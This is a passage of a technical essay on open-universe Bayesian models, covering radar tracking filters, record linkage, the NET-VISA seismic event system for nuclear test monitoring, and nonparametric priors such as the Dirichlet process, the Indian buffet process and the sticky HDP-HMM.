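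Say that a new area comes into view with an expected 0.02 undetected aircraft per square kilometre. The radar detects an aircraft with probability 0.9, and the clutter intensity is 0.01 per square kilometre. Leaving out movement and new arrivals, the same blip means very different things at different times:

| Earlier scans of the area | Undetected intensity | Probability that the blip is a new aircraft |
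|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.018 |

New arrivals keep the intensity from falling to zero. If they add 0.001 per square kilometre between scans, the probability levels off at about 0.09. Behind a hill, where the radar can't detect anything, d is zero, so empty scans don't lower the intensity. *Poisson multi-Bernoulli mixture conjugate prior for multiple extended target filtering* (Granström, Fatemi and Svensson, 2016) extended the filter to objects large enough to produce several detections at once. It used laser scanner data to illustrate the benefit of tracking undetected objects as well as detected ones.

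The clutter term matters as much as the undetected intensity. Most versions of the filter assume that false detections occur independently at a known rate, which is wrong if they come in bursts. García-Fernández, Xia and Svensson (2022), in *Poisson multi-Bernoulli mixture filter with general target-generated measurements and arbitrary clutter*, showed that the filter keeps its form under any clutter distribution, although the user must still specify that distribution. They found benefits in simulations with non-standard clutter.

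Mahler (2025) argues in *The Dynamical Behavior of Detected vs. Undetected Targets* that the filter's treatment of undetected aircraft is theoretically erroneous. The filter alternates between predicting how aircraft move and updating on new blips. An aircraft becomes "detected" when it produces a blip, but the prediction step doesn't involve detection, and the update step can't change an aircraft's state. Mahler proposes combining the steps, which he says partly rescues the idea. He also doubts that a filter can update detected and undetected aircraft separately, and argues that in heavy clutter, treating blips as first detections would create many nonexistent aircraft.

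The formula for r weakens the argument about clutter. If the clutter intensity in the example rises from 0.01 to 1, the probability in the first row falls from 0.64 to 0.018, so the filter adds many candidates but gives very few of them a high probability. This does not address Mahler's objection to the two steps, which is about whether the label "detected" has a consistent meaning in the model.

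### Twins and crossing aircraft

Two different objects can have records that look the same. For example, a register that gives only initials would list the twins James and John Flores both as J. Flores. Their records would agree on surname, birth year, birthplace and mother's name about as often as two records of one person would, so no number of such fields can distinguish twins from one person recorded twice.

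The Fellegi-Sunter model considers only whether two records describe the same person or two unrelated people. With a prior of 1 to 10,000, agreement on surname and birth year gave a match probability of 0.30. Agreement on two more fields, such as birthplace and mother's name, each with a likelihood ratio of 45, would raise it to 0.95 and then 0.999. If the records belong to two related people, each new agreement raises the probability of the wrong answer, just as each extra bad widget did for Jaynes's robot.

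A model with an unlimited number of people can make the same mistake. It allows for a second twin, but if it draws each person's surname, birthday and mother independently, it assigns almost no probability to two people matching so closely. The remedy is to model families, so that siblings share some attributes and twins share more.

Knowing how the files were made can also help. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) deals with pairs of files that each list a person at most once. If a school file and a hospital file each list two J. Flores with the same details, there must be two people, but we still can't tell which school record goes with which hospital record. The two pairings are equally likely, so each possible link has a probability of one half, and any definite answer a program gives is a guess.

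Two aircraft that cross on a radar screen present the same problem. Each scan shows two blips, so if neither is false, there must be two aircraft. If their paths cross at a wide angle, their speed and direction usually show which is which afterwards. If they fly close together for several minutes and then separate, one to the north and one to the south, it may be equally probable that either aircraft is the one that went north.

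Joint probabilistic data association then weights the two blips equally when it updates each track. If the blips are a kilometre north and a kilometre south of the midpoint, it places both aircraft at the midpoint, where there is no aircraft. Multiple hypothesis tracking reports two sensible tracks, but it may choose which aircraft follows which track because one assignment has a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.49. The sampler can swap the two tracks after the meeting point, so about half of its samples should have each assignment.

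A random-finite-set filter without labels gives the positions of both aircraft but does not identify which is which. The positions are enough to avoid a collision, but not to follow one particular aircraft. García-Fernández and colleagues point out that radar targets usually have no unique identity, and that labels are artificial variables added to estimate trajectories. If one of the aircraft later transmits an identity code, a method that has kept the earlier scans can use it to correct both tracks.

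## A deployed open-universe model: NET-VISA and nuclear test monitoring

Seismologists who monitor the ban on nuclear tests face the same problem as radar operators. From tremors recorded all over the world, they need to work out how many events there were, which tremors came from the same event, and which came from no event at all. *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, Arora's doctoral thesis, describes an open-universe probability model for this task called NET-VISA (Network Processing Vertically Integrated Seismic Analysis). All the analysts who monitor the ban have used its output since January 2018, so it has results from real operations as well as from tests of the model.

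### From tremors to a list of events

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. According to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before then and fewer than a dozen since, and 188 countries have signed. The treaty is not yet in force because 44 particular states must all ratify it first, but its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs the monitoring network provisionally. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. Most record waves travelling through the ground, sea or air, and the rest test the air for radioactive material.

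Software registers a detection when the signal at a station suddenly becomes much stronger than its recent average. It measures the detection's time, amplitude, direction and slowness, which is how long the wave takes to cross a given stretch of ground. Slowness roughly indicates how far away the source is.

A data centre in Vienna then combines detections from different stations into an automatic list of events, which is ready about six hours after the data arrive. Analysts review this list, deleting false events, separating events that the software merged, joining events that it split, and adding any that it missed. Everything they keep goes into the Late Event Bulletin, while the Reviewed Event Bulletin contains only those events that enough stations recorded, including at least three of the network's primary seismic stations. Deciding whether an event could be an explosion is a separate,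 later step.

Software called Global Association has combined the detections since 2001. It divides the Earth's surface into grid cells and, for each cell, looks for combinations of detections that an event there could explain. This produces many overlapping candidates. Global Association chooses among them using seismological rules with many settings, which are difficult and slow to tune.

### The probability model

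NET-VISA starts with a number statement for the events in a given period. Each event has a time, a location, a depth and a magnitude, and the model treats it as a single point in space and time.

An event sends out several types of wave, called phases, which travel at different speeds or along different paths. The P wave, a compression wave, arrives first. Each phase produces at most one detection at a station, and the probability of detection depends on the event's magnitude, its depth and its distance from the station. As in radar tracking, a missing detection therefore counts as evidence against an event. Conventional location methods use only the stations that detected the event.

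When a wave does produce a detection, the model compares the arrival time with the time predicted by standard travel tables. The difference, called the residual, has a Laplace distribution:

f(x) = exp(−|x − b| / μ) / (2μ)

Here b is the centre and μ is the scale. With b = 0 and μ = 1 second, a residual of six seconds has about 1/400 of the density at the centre. Under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, it would have about 1/8,100, so the Laplace distribution penalises an occasional badly timed arrival much less. NET-VISA uses the same formula for direction and slowness.

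*Unifying Logic and Probability* puts the proportion of false detections, which don't come from any event, at 90 per cent. The model gives each station its own rate of false detections. It also allows for coda detections, which occur when the vibrations that follow a wave set off the detector again. A coda detection depends on the earlier detection and only indirectly on the event. The model treats every detection as exactly one of an arrival from an event, a coda detection or a false detection.

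NET-VISA learns most of these distributions from the analysts' past bulletins, so nobody has to tune them by hand. The operational version relearned many of them every week from the last 60 days of the Late Event Bulletin. The location prior comes from ten years of a denser international earthquake catalogue and stays fixed.

### Scoring an event

To decide whether a proposed event is real, NET-VISA compares two explanations of the same detections:

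event score = P(the event exists and produced them) / P(no event, and they are false or coda detections)

Suppose the prior odds of an event of a certain size at a certain place and time are 1 to 100,000. Four stations would each detect the event with probability 0.8, and the probability that a station has a false detection with matching properties is 0.01. Each station with a matching detection then multiplies the score by 0.8 / 0.01 = 80, and each station without one multiplies it by 0.2.

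| Stations with a matching detection | Event score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 0.003 |
| 3 of 4 | 1.02 |
| 4 of 4 | 410 |

The program searches for the best set of events using four moves:

1. The birth move takes each detection, assumes it is a P wave, and proposes an event that would explain it.
2. The improve-arrival move reassigns detections among the events.
3. The improve-event move tries 100 random changes to an event's location, depth, time and magnitude and keeps the best. The changes are limited to 2 degrees of latitude and longitude, 100 km of depth, 5 seconds and 2 units of magnitude.
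4. The death move removes any event with a score below one, such as the event in the first row of the table.

These births and deaths are simpler than reversible jumps because the program searches only for the most probable set of events. It outputs a single list, with no probabilities for other possible numbers of events. The search is also heuristic, so it may miss the most probable set.

### Results against the analysts' bulletins

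*Global seismic monitoring as probabilistic inference*, the first report on the system, said that it clearly improved on the existing software and found some events that the analysts had missed. The main comparisons since then use three measures. The miss rate is the share of events in the analysts' bulletin that are missing from the automatic list, and overlap is the share that appear on it. Inconsistency is the share of events on the automatic list that are not in the analysts' bulletin.

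| Data | Measure | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, magnitudes 3 to 4 | Miss rate | 27.4% | 11.1% |
| July 2018 to July 2019 | Overlap | 69.75% | 86.36% |
| July 2018 to July 2019 | Inconsistency | 55.90% | 52.54% |

The 2009 figures come from *Unifying Logic and Probability* and cover 27,294 events, so NET-VISA missed about 3,000 of them and Global Association missed about 7,500. This matches the roughly 60 per cent reduction that Arora reports. The figures for 2018 and 2019 come from daily operations.

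Between these two periods, the data centre ran NET-VISA offline on data from the whole of 2013. NET-VISA listed 62,487 events, compared with 54,327 for Global Association and 42,782 in the Late Event Bulletin. Despite its longer list, NET-VISA had both higher overlap with the Reviewed Event Bulletin and lower inconsistency.

An inconsistency above 50 per cent can overstate the share of false events, because the Reviewed Event Bulletin leaves out real events that too few stations recorded. The review *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments* (Nikolova and Spiliopoulos, 2023) reports that these omissions rose from 4 per cent of events in the Late Event Bulletin in 2002 to 26 per cent in 2022. NET-VISA also formed some events that break the rules for inclusion, and applying those rules to its output reduced its performance by 5 per cent.

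The 2009 and 2013 tests compared NET-VISA and Global Association against the analysts' bulletin. This gave Global Association an advantage because the analysts start from its list of events. They saw every real event it found, but had to find the ones it missed another way. NET-VISA still did better.

From 2018, however, the analysts also reviewed the extra events NET-VISA had found. When they accepted one, it counted as a success for NET-VISA and usually as a miss for Global Association. The 17-percentage-point gap in overlap for 2018 and 2019 is therefore partly due to how the analysts made the reference bulletin.

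These comparisons measure how much of the analysts' final list the software can produce before they begin, but not how many real events both the software and the analysts missed. NET-VISA also learns from the Late Event Bulletin, so it may repeat the analysts' mistakes. Almost all of the events are earthquakes, so a high overlap is weak evidence of how well the software detects explosions.

Two comparisons use a reference other than the analysts' bulletins. The first used a set of events from 2013 whose locations seismologists knew to within 5 km from independent data. Of these, 93 appeared in all three lists (Global Association's, NET-VISA's and the Late Event Bulletin), and another 93 appeared only in NET-VISA's. A further 20 were in NET-VISA's list and the Late Event Bulletin, and 8 were only in the Late Event Bulletin. For the second comparison, which used dense regional networks, *Unifying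 Logic and Probability* reports that NET-VISA found up to 50 per cent more real events than the analysts' final bulletins. Both results are good evidence that NET-VISA finds real events the analysts miss. But they come from places where other instruments could confirm the events, and these may not include the remote places where a secret test is hardest to detect.

### What the extra events cost

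Extra events take up analysts' time, so the data centre ran two small tests before using NET-VISA in operations. In the first, two analysts re-examined three days of data that they and their colleagues had already reviewed. NET-VISA produced 116 additional events, and the analysts accepted 42 (36 per cent). Only six of those met the rules for the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

The second test covered five days and left out the events that analysts had originally found by scanning the data for what the automatic list had missed. NET-VISA proposed 177 events, and the analysts accepted 75 (42 per cent), of which 33 met the rules. This test is closer to normal work, where NET-VISA could save the analysts some of the scanning. The analysts rejected most of the proposed events in both tests.

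The data centre began producing a NET-VISA list in July 2017, and from January 2018 all analysts checked its additional events after reviewing Global Association's list. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA in the IDC bulletin production*, by Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, compares periods of 1,200 days before and after this change. The Late Event Bulletin grew by 4.6 per cent, or about seven events a day. A rise in natural earthquakes probably does not explain the increase, because Global Association's list became slightly shorter over the same years.

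### Could the location prior hide an explosion?

Earthquakes cluster along the boundaries of tectonic plates, so a location prior learned from past earthquakes helps reject false events elsewhere. But a country could test a weapon where earthquakes almost never happen, and the prior would then count against the kind of event the network was built to detect.

NET-VISA's designers added a uniform component to the prior for this reason:

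prior density = (1 − ε) × density learned from earthquakes + ε × uniform density over the Earth

The uniform component represents man-made events, which could happen anywhere. It gives every place a positive prior, even one with no recorded earthquakes, in keeping with Cromwell's rule.

A positive prior can still be very small. Suppose ε is 0.01 and an active region of 100,000 square kilometres has 1 per cent of all earthquakes. The prior density in that region is about 10⁻⁷ per square kilometre. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so the density in a place with no earthquakes is 0.01 / 510,000,000, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. An event there would have prior odds about 5,000 times lower than one in the active region.

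The data centre answers this objection with the example of the North Korean nuclear test of February 2013, which NET-VISA detected with an event score of 821.5 and a location score of −12.7. The location score is the logarithm of a probability, so it is always negative. In the 2013 data, it ranged from −4.4 in the most favoured location to −23.8 in the least favoured. The data centre argues that a penalty of 12.7 barely matters beside a total of 821.5.

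This comparison is valid only if the event score is also a logarithm, although the published definition describes it as a ratio. If 821.5 were a plain ratio, a factor of e⁻¹²·⁷, or about 3 in a million, would matter a great deal. If both are natural logarithms, the location penalty is only about 1.5 per cent of the total, and the reply is sound for this explosion.

The location penalty matters more for a weak event, because it depends on where the event happens, while the evidence for the event grows with the number of stations that detect it. In the example with four stations, each matching detection multiplied the score by 80, which adds 4.4 to its natural logarithm. The 2013 test's logarithmic location score was 8.3 below the best one, which cancels out the evidence from about two stations. For the least favoured location, the difference is 19.4, which cancels out the evidence from more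 than four. A penalty of this size makes little difference to an event with a logarithmic score in the hundreds, but it could outweigh the evidence for an event that only three or four stations detect.

North Korea had also tested weapons in 2006 and 2009, so the 2013 explosion was not the first sign of activity in the area. A first test in an unexpected place would be a harder case. Any replacement for Global Association would have to do at least as well as that system, which uses no map of past earthquakes in this way and detected all six North Korean tests from 2006 to 2017, including the first, which had a magnitude of only 4.1.

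In *The Effects of Uniform Prior and Event Definition Criteria on the NET-VISA Bulletin*, Arora, Arora and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of NET-VISA's learned prior by replacing it with a uniform one. The system then listed many more events and matched more of those in both analysts' bulletins, but it also produced a very large number of false events. The learned prior had therefore been suppressing some events that analysts considered real. Also requiring events to meet the bulletin's rules reduced the list to a manageable size, but the results were slightly worse than those of the standard model.

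Another option is to keep the learned prior and accept events with lower scores. When choosing how much data to learn from, the data centre gave ten times as much weight to a missed event as to a false one. With that weighting, an analyst should see any event with a probability above 1/11, which corresponds to a score above 0.1 rather than 1. This would help a little, but in the example, lowering the threshold tenfold is equivalent to adding the evidence from only about half a station, which is much less than the location penalty.

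### Where the two systems disagree

NET-VISA misses some events that Global Association finds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association method*, compared both systems with the Late Event Bulletin, an international catalogue and a Chinese one. NET-VISA was generally better, but they suggest it may have missed some events because these were in regions with few earthquakes, where a lack of historical data led to unreasonable scores. We would expect such misses if the objection to the location prior is right.

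However, maps of the Late Event Bulletin show more events in some regions with few earthquakes after analysts began using NET-VISA in 2018. The location prior may therefore hide some events in quiet regions even though NET-VISA finds more there overall. NET-VISA did slightly worse than Global Association on events deeper than 300 km, but there were too few of these for a firm conclusion, and nuclear tests take place near the surface.

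The event counts of NET-VISA and Global Association differ most in the Eastern Mediterranean. Between July 2018 and September 2019, NET-VISA listed 3,188 events there and Global Association listed 1,478, a ratio of 2.16 compared with 1.16 worldwide. Analysts confirmed at least some of the additional events.

The most likely explanation for the surplus is a single station on Crete. NET-VISA linked 5,050 of its detections to events in the region, while Global Association linked only 331. The station is auxiliary, so its detections don't count towards the minimum number of primary stations required for the Reviewed Event Bulletin, and many of the additional events may be real but ineligible. Global Association may also have wrongly placed some shallow events in the deep earthquake zone beneath the Aegean. Even if both explanations are correct, some of the additional events may still be false.

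### Replacing Global Association

For years, NET-VISA only supplemented Global Association. Ali and colleagues recommended swapping the two, so that analysts would start from NET-VISA's list and spend less time scanning for missed events. In June 2023, Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues were still testing a version set up to run the full sequence of automatic lists (*Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*).

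Weekly relearning was one concern, because an error during training could disrupt operations. In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA to Incorporate Long Term Priors*, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues replaced it with distributions learned once from about ten years of data. In a test on eight weeks of events, overlap with the Late Event Bulletin rose from 0.770 to 0.780. A combined error measure that counts missed events about ten times as heavily as false ones fell from 0.233 to 0.228. The gain in accuracy is small, so the main benefit is stability.

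At its 65th session, Working Group B, the member states' technical committee, approved replacing Global Association with NET-VISA as the analysts' starting point. NORSAR (2025), the Norwegian institute that runs six of the stations, dates the session to just before a conference in September 2025. According to CTBTO, analysts are to start from the list produced by the latest version of NET-VISA with the ten-year distributions. NET-VISA is in operational use, but the annual report, published in June 2026, records only the approval, not a completed switch, and still refers to the plan to swap out "the current event formation algorithm".

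After the swap, the analysts' bulletins will favour NET-VISA instead of Global Association, because the analysts will see NET-VISA's events first. Events that only Global Association would have found could go unnoticed unless somebody keeps running it as a check.

### SIG-VISA

NET-VISA still relies on the detection software at each station. If a signal is just below the threshold, the software reports no detection, and NET-VISA treats this the same as silence. Suppose ten stations each receive a faint signal that is three times as probable if there was an event. Together, the signals are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as probable if there was an event, but if none crosses the threshold, NET-VISA has no detections from which to propose one.

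SIG-VISA (Signal-based Vertically Integrated Seismic Analysis) removes the detection step by modelling the recorded waveforms themselves. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) describes a system that infers the arrival times and amplitudes of the waves together with the events. A faint signal can then contribute to the result without first being classed as a detection.

Waveforms also carry information that a list of arrival times leaves out. Two events at nearly the same place send waves through the same rock, so a station records similar patterns from both. One station's recordings of five events at the North Korean test site show this. SIG-VISA combines waveform similarity with travel times in a single probability calculation. Seismologists previously had no principled way to do this. The similarity helps only if the network has already recorded an event nearby, so for a first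 test at a new site SIG-VISA would have to rely on the rest of the model.

The original plan in 2009 included SIG-VISA as a second stage after NET-VISA, but in 2020 it was still a research prototype. The CTBTO report for 2025 does not list it among the software going into operation. The organisation is preparing separate tools that compare the waveforms of new events with those of past ones, for use when a member state asks for a detailed analysis of a particular event.

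## Models with no limit on clusters, features or states

NET-VISA and the urn program each contain a number statement, a prior on how many events or balls there are. Carbonetto and colleagues object that in many domains nobody can reasonably supply such a prior. For example, it is hard to say how many topics to expect in a few thousand scientific abstracts. A nonparametric prior removes the need to specify this by assuming infinitely many components, only some of which appear in a finite dataset. The number that appear can grow as more data come in.

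The Dirichlet process is a prior for items that each belong to one cluster, the Indian buffet process for items that can have several features, and the infinite hidden Markov model for sequences.

### The Chinese restaurant process

The easiest way to describe the Dirichlet process is as a seating plan. Customers (the items) enter a restaurant with an unlimited number of tables (the clusters), and each one either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. Once n customers have sat down, the probabilities for the next one are

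P(joins cluster k) = nₖ / (n + α)

P(starts a new cluster) = α / (n + α)

where nₖ is the number of customers already at table k. The number α, called the concentration parameter, controls how readily new clusters form. If α is 1, the second customer starts a new table with probability 1/2, and after 100 customers the probability has fallen to 1/101, or about 0.0099.

The expected number of clusters is the sum of these probabilities. With α = 1, it is about 5.2 for 100 items, 7.5 for 1,000 and 9.8 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase in the data adds about 2.3 clusters. With α = 10, it is about 24 for 100 items.

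The probability of a grouping does not depend on the order in which the items arrive. Suppose α is 1 and three items form a pair and a single. If the second item joins the first and the third starts a new cluster, the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. If the second starts a new cluster and the third joins the first, the probability is also 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. A Gibbs sampler can therefore remove any item from its cluster and reassign it as if it had arrived last.

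To cluster real data, we also need to know how well an item fits each cluster, including one that doesn't exist yet. The base distribution is the fixed distribution from which the prior draws the properties of each new component. Take the earlier mixture of two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 4, and suppose that each has 50 of the first 100 points. Let α be 1, and let the base distribution for the centre of a new cluster be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The weight of each option is the number of points in the cluster (or α for a new one) times the density of the next point there:

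| | Point at 4 | Point at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster centred at 0 | 50 × 0.00013 = 0.0067 | 50 × 8 × 10⁻²³ = 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Cluster centred at 4 | 50 × 0.40 = 20 | 50 × 6 × 10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| New cluster | 1 × 0.037 = 0.037 | 1 × 0.024 = 0.024 |

The point at 4 joins the cluster there with probability 0.998. For the point at 10, the odds favour a new cluster by about 80,000 to one. The finite mixture could not add a cluster, so it assigned that point to the cluster at 4 with near certainty.

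Under the formula, the probability of a new cluster doesn't depend on how many clusters have appeared so far. After 100 items it is 0.0099 whether those items form one cluster or sixty. Modellers usually deal with this by putting a prior on α, so that a dataset with many clusters raises the estimate of α and therefore the probability of another cluster.

### Breaking a stick

The seating plan never mentions the infinitely many components, but an equivalent construction does. Take a stick of length 1 and break off a random fraction v₁, which becomes the weight of the first component. Then break off a fraction v₂ of what is left for the second component, and continue forever:

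vₖ ~ Beta(1, α)

wₖ = vₖ × (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₖ₋₁)

Fractions drawn from the Beta(1, α) distribution average 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, the expected weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and after ten breaks only about 0.001 of the stick remains on average. With α = 10, about 0.39 remains. Each component gets its own parameters θₖ from the base distribution. If we assign items to components according to these weights and average over all the ways the stick could break, we get the probabilities of the Chinese restaurant process.

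The weights and parameters together make up a random distribution G, which places weight wₖ on the value θₖ. Teh, Jordan and colleagues (2005), in *Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes*, give the formal definition. G follows a Dirichlet process with concentration α and base distribution H if, for every way of dividing the possible parameter values into regions A₁ to Aᵣ,

(G(A₁), …, G(Aᵣ)) ~ Dirichlet(αH(A₁), …, αH(Aᵣ))

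A Dirichlet distribution generates random shares that sum to one. Here a region's average share is its probability under H, and a larger α keeps the share closer to that average. If H gives a region a probability of 0.3, the standard deviation of its share is 0.32 with α = 1 and 0.046 with α = 100.

### Infinitely many is not the same as unknown

A Dirichlet process has infinitely many components, so it differs from a finite model with an unknown number of components, though the two are easy to confuse. Carbonetto and colleagues compare them on the task of inferring how many colours of Smarties are in a box from sweets drawn at random. For the finite model, their BLOG program draws the number of colours from a Poisson distribution and makes each colour equally likely at every draw. The nonparametric version has no number statement. It uses an infinite sequence of colours with stick-breaking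 weights and counts only the "active" colours, which are those that appear in the sample.

Suppose 100 draws have shown four colours, and the colours are easy to tell apart. In the BLOG version, with a Poisson mean of 5, the probability that the next sweet has a fifth colour is about one in five billion, because 100 draws would almost certainly have included a fifth colour if there were one. In the nonparametric version with α = 1, it is about one in a hundred. Part of this gap comes from the BLOG version's assumption that all colours are equally common, since a finite model with unequal shares would also allow for a rare fifth colour. But with a finite model, the data can make it nearly certain that every colour has appeared. This is impossible with a Dirichlet process because the total number of colours is infinite by assumption, so we can infer only how many appear in a given sample. *Beam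 Sampling for the Infinite Hidden Markov Model* describes this as inference over the size of the submodel that explains the data, instead of a search over finite models.

Nonparametric Bayesian Logic, the extension of BLOG by Carbonetto and colleagues, lets a programmer use Dirichlet processes by leaving out the number statement for a type of object. Carbonetto and colleagues tested it on citation matching, with unknown numbers of papers and authors. On the four sets of citations that Pasula and colleagues had used, the program recovered between 84 and 93 per cent of the papers' clusters perfectly, compared with 93 to 97 per cent for Pasula's more specialised model. The program did better than simple phrase matching on two sets and worse on the other two. This is a respectable result for a model that took only a few lines of code and no labelled training data, but it doesn't show that the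 new prior improved accuracy. Dirichlet processes also suit records poorly, because they lack the microclustering property.

The language keeps number statements for cases where the number of objects is known. For example, a chess set has eight black pawns, but a Dirichlet process that distinguishes objects only by their attributes cannot use this fact.

Dirichlet process mixtures are still in everyday use. The Python library scikit-learn includes one that truncates the stick-breaking process at a maximum number of components set by the user.

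### The Indian buffet process

Putting each item in exactly one cluster makes sense for citations, which each refer to one paper, but not for patients, who can have several diseases at once. A model can instead give each item shares in several components. Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006) point out in *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models* that these shares have to sum to one, so having more of one component means having less of the others. That constraint doesn't suit diseases, because having diabetes doesn't make a patient less asthmatic.

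The Indian buffet process, which Griffiths and Ghahramani devised in 2005, gives each item a yes or no for every feature. We can picture a table with one row per patient and infinitely many columns, one for each possible hidden cause of symptoms. These may include known diseases, genetic or environmental factors, and diseases that nobody has identified. The name comes from London restaurants whose lunchtime buffets seem to have no end. The process fills in the table one row at a time:

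1. Patient i has each feature already seen with probability mₖ / i, where mₖ is the number of earlier patients who have it.
2. Patient i then brings Poisson(α / i) new features.

With α = 2, on average, the first patient has two features, the second adds one new feature, and the tenth adds 0.2. The expected total for ten patients is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 5.9. Each patient still has two features on average, because later patients share more existing ones. In a simulation by Ghahramani and colleagues with α = 10, the first customer took 17 dishes, the second took 7 of those and 3 new ones, and the third took 8 old dishes and 2 new ones.

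The Indian buffet process is the limit, as K goes to infinity, of a model with K features, each with its own probability drawn from Beta(α/K, 1). An item has α / (1 + α/K) features on average. For α = 2, that is 1.67 with ten possible features and 1.996 with a thousand. The average stays finite as K grows because the mean probability of each feature falls roughly in proportion to 1/K.

Wood, Griffiths and Ghahramani (2012), in *A Non-Parametric Bayesian Method for Inferring Hidden Causes*, likewise assume that there is no limit on how many causes exist, but that only finitely many affect the observations. Earlier Bayesian methods put a prior on the number of causes and used reversible jumps to move between different numbers. With an unbounded number, a Gibbs sampler can be used instead. Wood and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated data and then used theirs to look for hidden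 causes in a real medical dataset. *Poisson Latent Feature Calculus for Generalized Indian Buffet Processes* (2014) lists other applications of the Indian buffet process, including models of people's choices and of interactions between proteins.

The Indian buffet process removes the limit on the number of features but makes other strong assumptions. *Restricted Indian Buffet Processes* (2015) criticizes one of them, that the number of features per item always has a Poisson distribution, even in versions with two or three parameters. If the items are hospital patients and α = 2, for example, 13.5 per cent of them have no features, which would be strange. The restricted version allows any distribution for the number of features per item.

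The total also grows without limit as patients are added. With α = 2, it rises from 5.9 for ten patients to 10.4 for a hundred and 15.0 for a thousand. If the real number of causes is finite, the model may therefore add unnecessary ones. *The convergent Indian buffet process* (2022) proposes a version in which the distribution of the total converges as the data grow.

### States that the sequence can return to

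A hidden Markov model explains a sequence of observations through hidden states. In a recording of a meeting, for example, the state could be the person speaking. Each state has one probability distribution over observations and another over the next state. The standard version needs a fixed number of states. Beal, Ghahramani and Rasmussen (2001) removed that limit in *The Infinite Hidden Markov Model*.

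If each state had its own Dirichlet process for choosing the next state, the sequence would never return to any state. Suppose the states are speakers in a meeting, each with a voice pitch drawn from a bell curve. Anna's and Ben's Dirichlet processes each give an infinite list of possible next speakers, with pitches such as 118.3072… Hz. Two independent draws from a continuous distribution have probability zero of being exactly equal, so nobody on Anna's list is also on Ben's. If Ben speaks after Anna, the next speaker comes from Ben's list, where everybody is new. That person's list also contains only new people, and so on for the rest of the meeting.

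The hierarchical Dirichlet process of Teh and colleagues solves this by drawing the base distribution itself from a Dirichlet process:

G₀ ~ DP(γ, H)

Gⱼ ~ DP(α, G₀) for each state j

G₀ puts all its weight on separate points, so it acts as a shared list of states. Each state's process Gⱼ puts its own weights on the states in this list. Ben can follow both Anna and Carla, though he may follow one more often.

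Beal and colleagues had described the same idea as a two-stage procedure. The procedure usually repeats an earlier transition from the current state, with probability proportional to how often that transition has occurred. Otherwise it draws from a shared "oracle", which returns an existing state in proportion to how often the oracle has returned it before, or occasionally a new state. Suppose α and γ are both 1, with nine earlier transitions from the current state and 19 earlier draws from the oracle. The procedure draws from the oracle with probability 1/10, and that draw gives a new state with probability 1/20, so the overall probability of a new state is 1/200. Teh and colleagues showed that this procedure is equivalent to their hierarchical model, which gave them a valid MCMC method to replace the earlier heuristic one.

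After training on 20 sentences from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the infinite hidden Markov model predicted the letters in 40 other sentences from the book better than ordinary hidden Markov models did. The ordinary models were trained with three different methods and with every number of states from 1 to 60.

The hierarchical Dirichlet process also works for data without an order. Teh and colleagues used it to find topics in 5,838 abstracts about nematode worms, treating each abstract as a collection of words from several topics. It predicted unseen abstracts as well as the best standard topic model with a fixed number of topics between 10 and 120, without anyone having to set the number in advance. These tests measure prediction, so they don't show that the inferred topics or states correspond to anything real.

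### Who is speaking?

In some applications the states themselves matter. One is speaker diarization, which means dividing a recording by speaker when the number of speakers is unknown. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2011), in *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, found that the infinite hidden Markov model tends to split one person into several states and switch rapidly between them. The hierarchical prior treats staying in a state no differently from moving to another, so rapid switching isn't especially improbable. Once a sampler has found such a pattern, the model's tendency to repeat earlier transitions makes the pattern hard to leave.

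The "sticky" version adds an amount κ to the weight for staying in the current state. The expected probability of staying is then

(α × βⱼ + κ) / (α + κ)

where βⱼ is the weight of state j on the shared list. If α is 1 and βⱼ is 0.2, this probability is 0.2 without the extra term and 0.92 with κ = 9. Fox and colleagues divided the audio into steps of a quarter of a second, so a speaker who continues with probability 0.92 talks for about three seconds on average, compared with about a third of a second at 0.2. The data also help to determine κ. Beal and colleagues had included a similar bias in their original model, but the hierarchical version had dropped it.

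Fox and colleagues tested the model on 21 meetings from a standard benchmark, most with four to six speakers. The error rate is roughly the share of speaking time given the wrong label.

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Sticky model | 17.84% |
| Same model without stickiness | 23.91% |
| Best system in a 2007 competition | 18.37% |
| Sticky model with one bell curve per voice | 34.97% |
| Dirichlet process mixture that ignores time order | 72.67% |

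The sticky model's narrow lead over the competition winner depends on one meeting. Fox and colleagues ran the sampler five times longer for that meeting because it had trouble separating two similar voices. Without the longer run, the overall error rate was 19.01 per cent, so it is fairer to say that the two systems performed about equally well, although the winner needed careful tuning on training data. The table also shows that stickiness accounted for only part of the improvement. A single bell curve describes a voice badly, so the best version gave each speaker a Dirichlet process mixture of bell curves. The mixtures also helped without stickiness, cutting the error rate from 36.89 to 23.91 per cent. But without stickiness, the model could treat a change in one person's voice as either another bell curve or another speaker, and stickiness made the second explanation less probable.

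Fox and colleagues capped the number of states at 15 to make the computation practical. The sampler never came close to using them all, so the cap did no harm here, but choosing it required knowing that the meetings were small.

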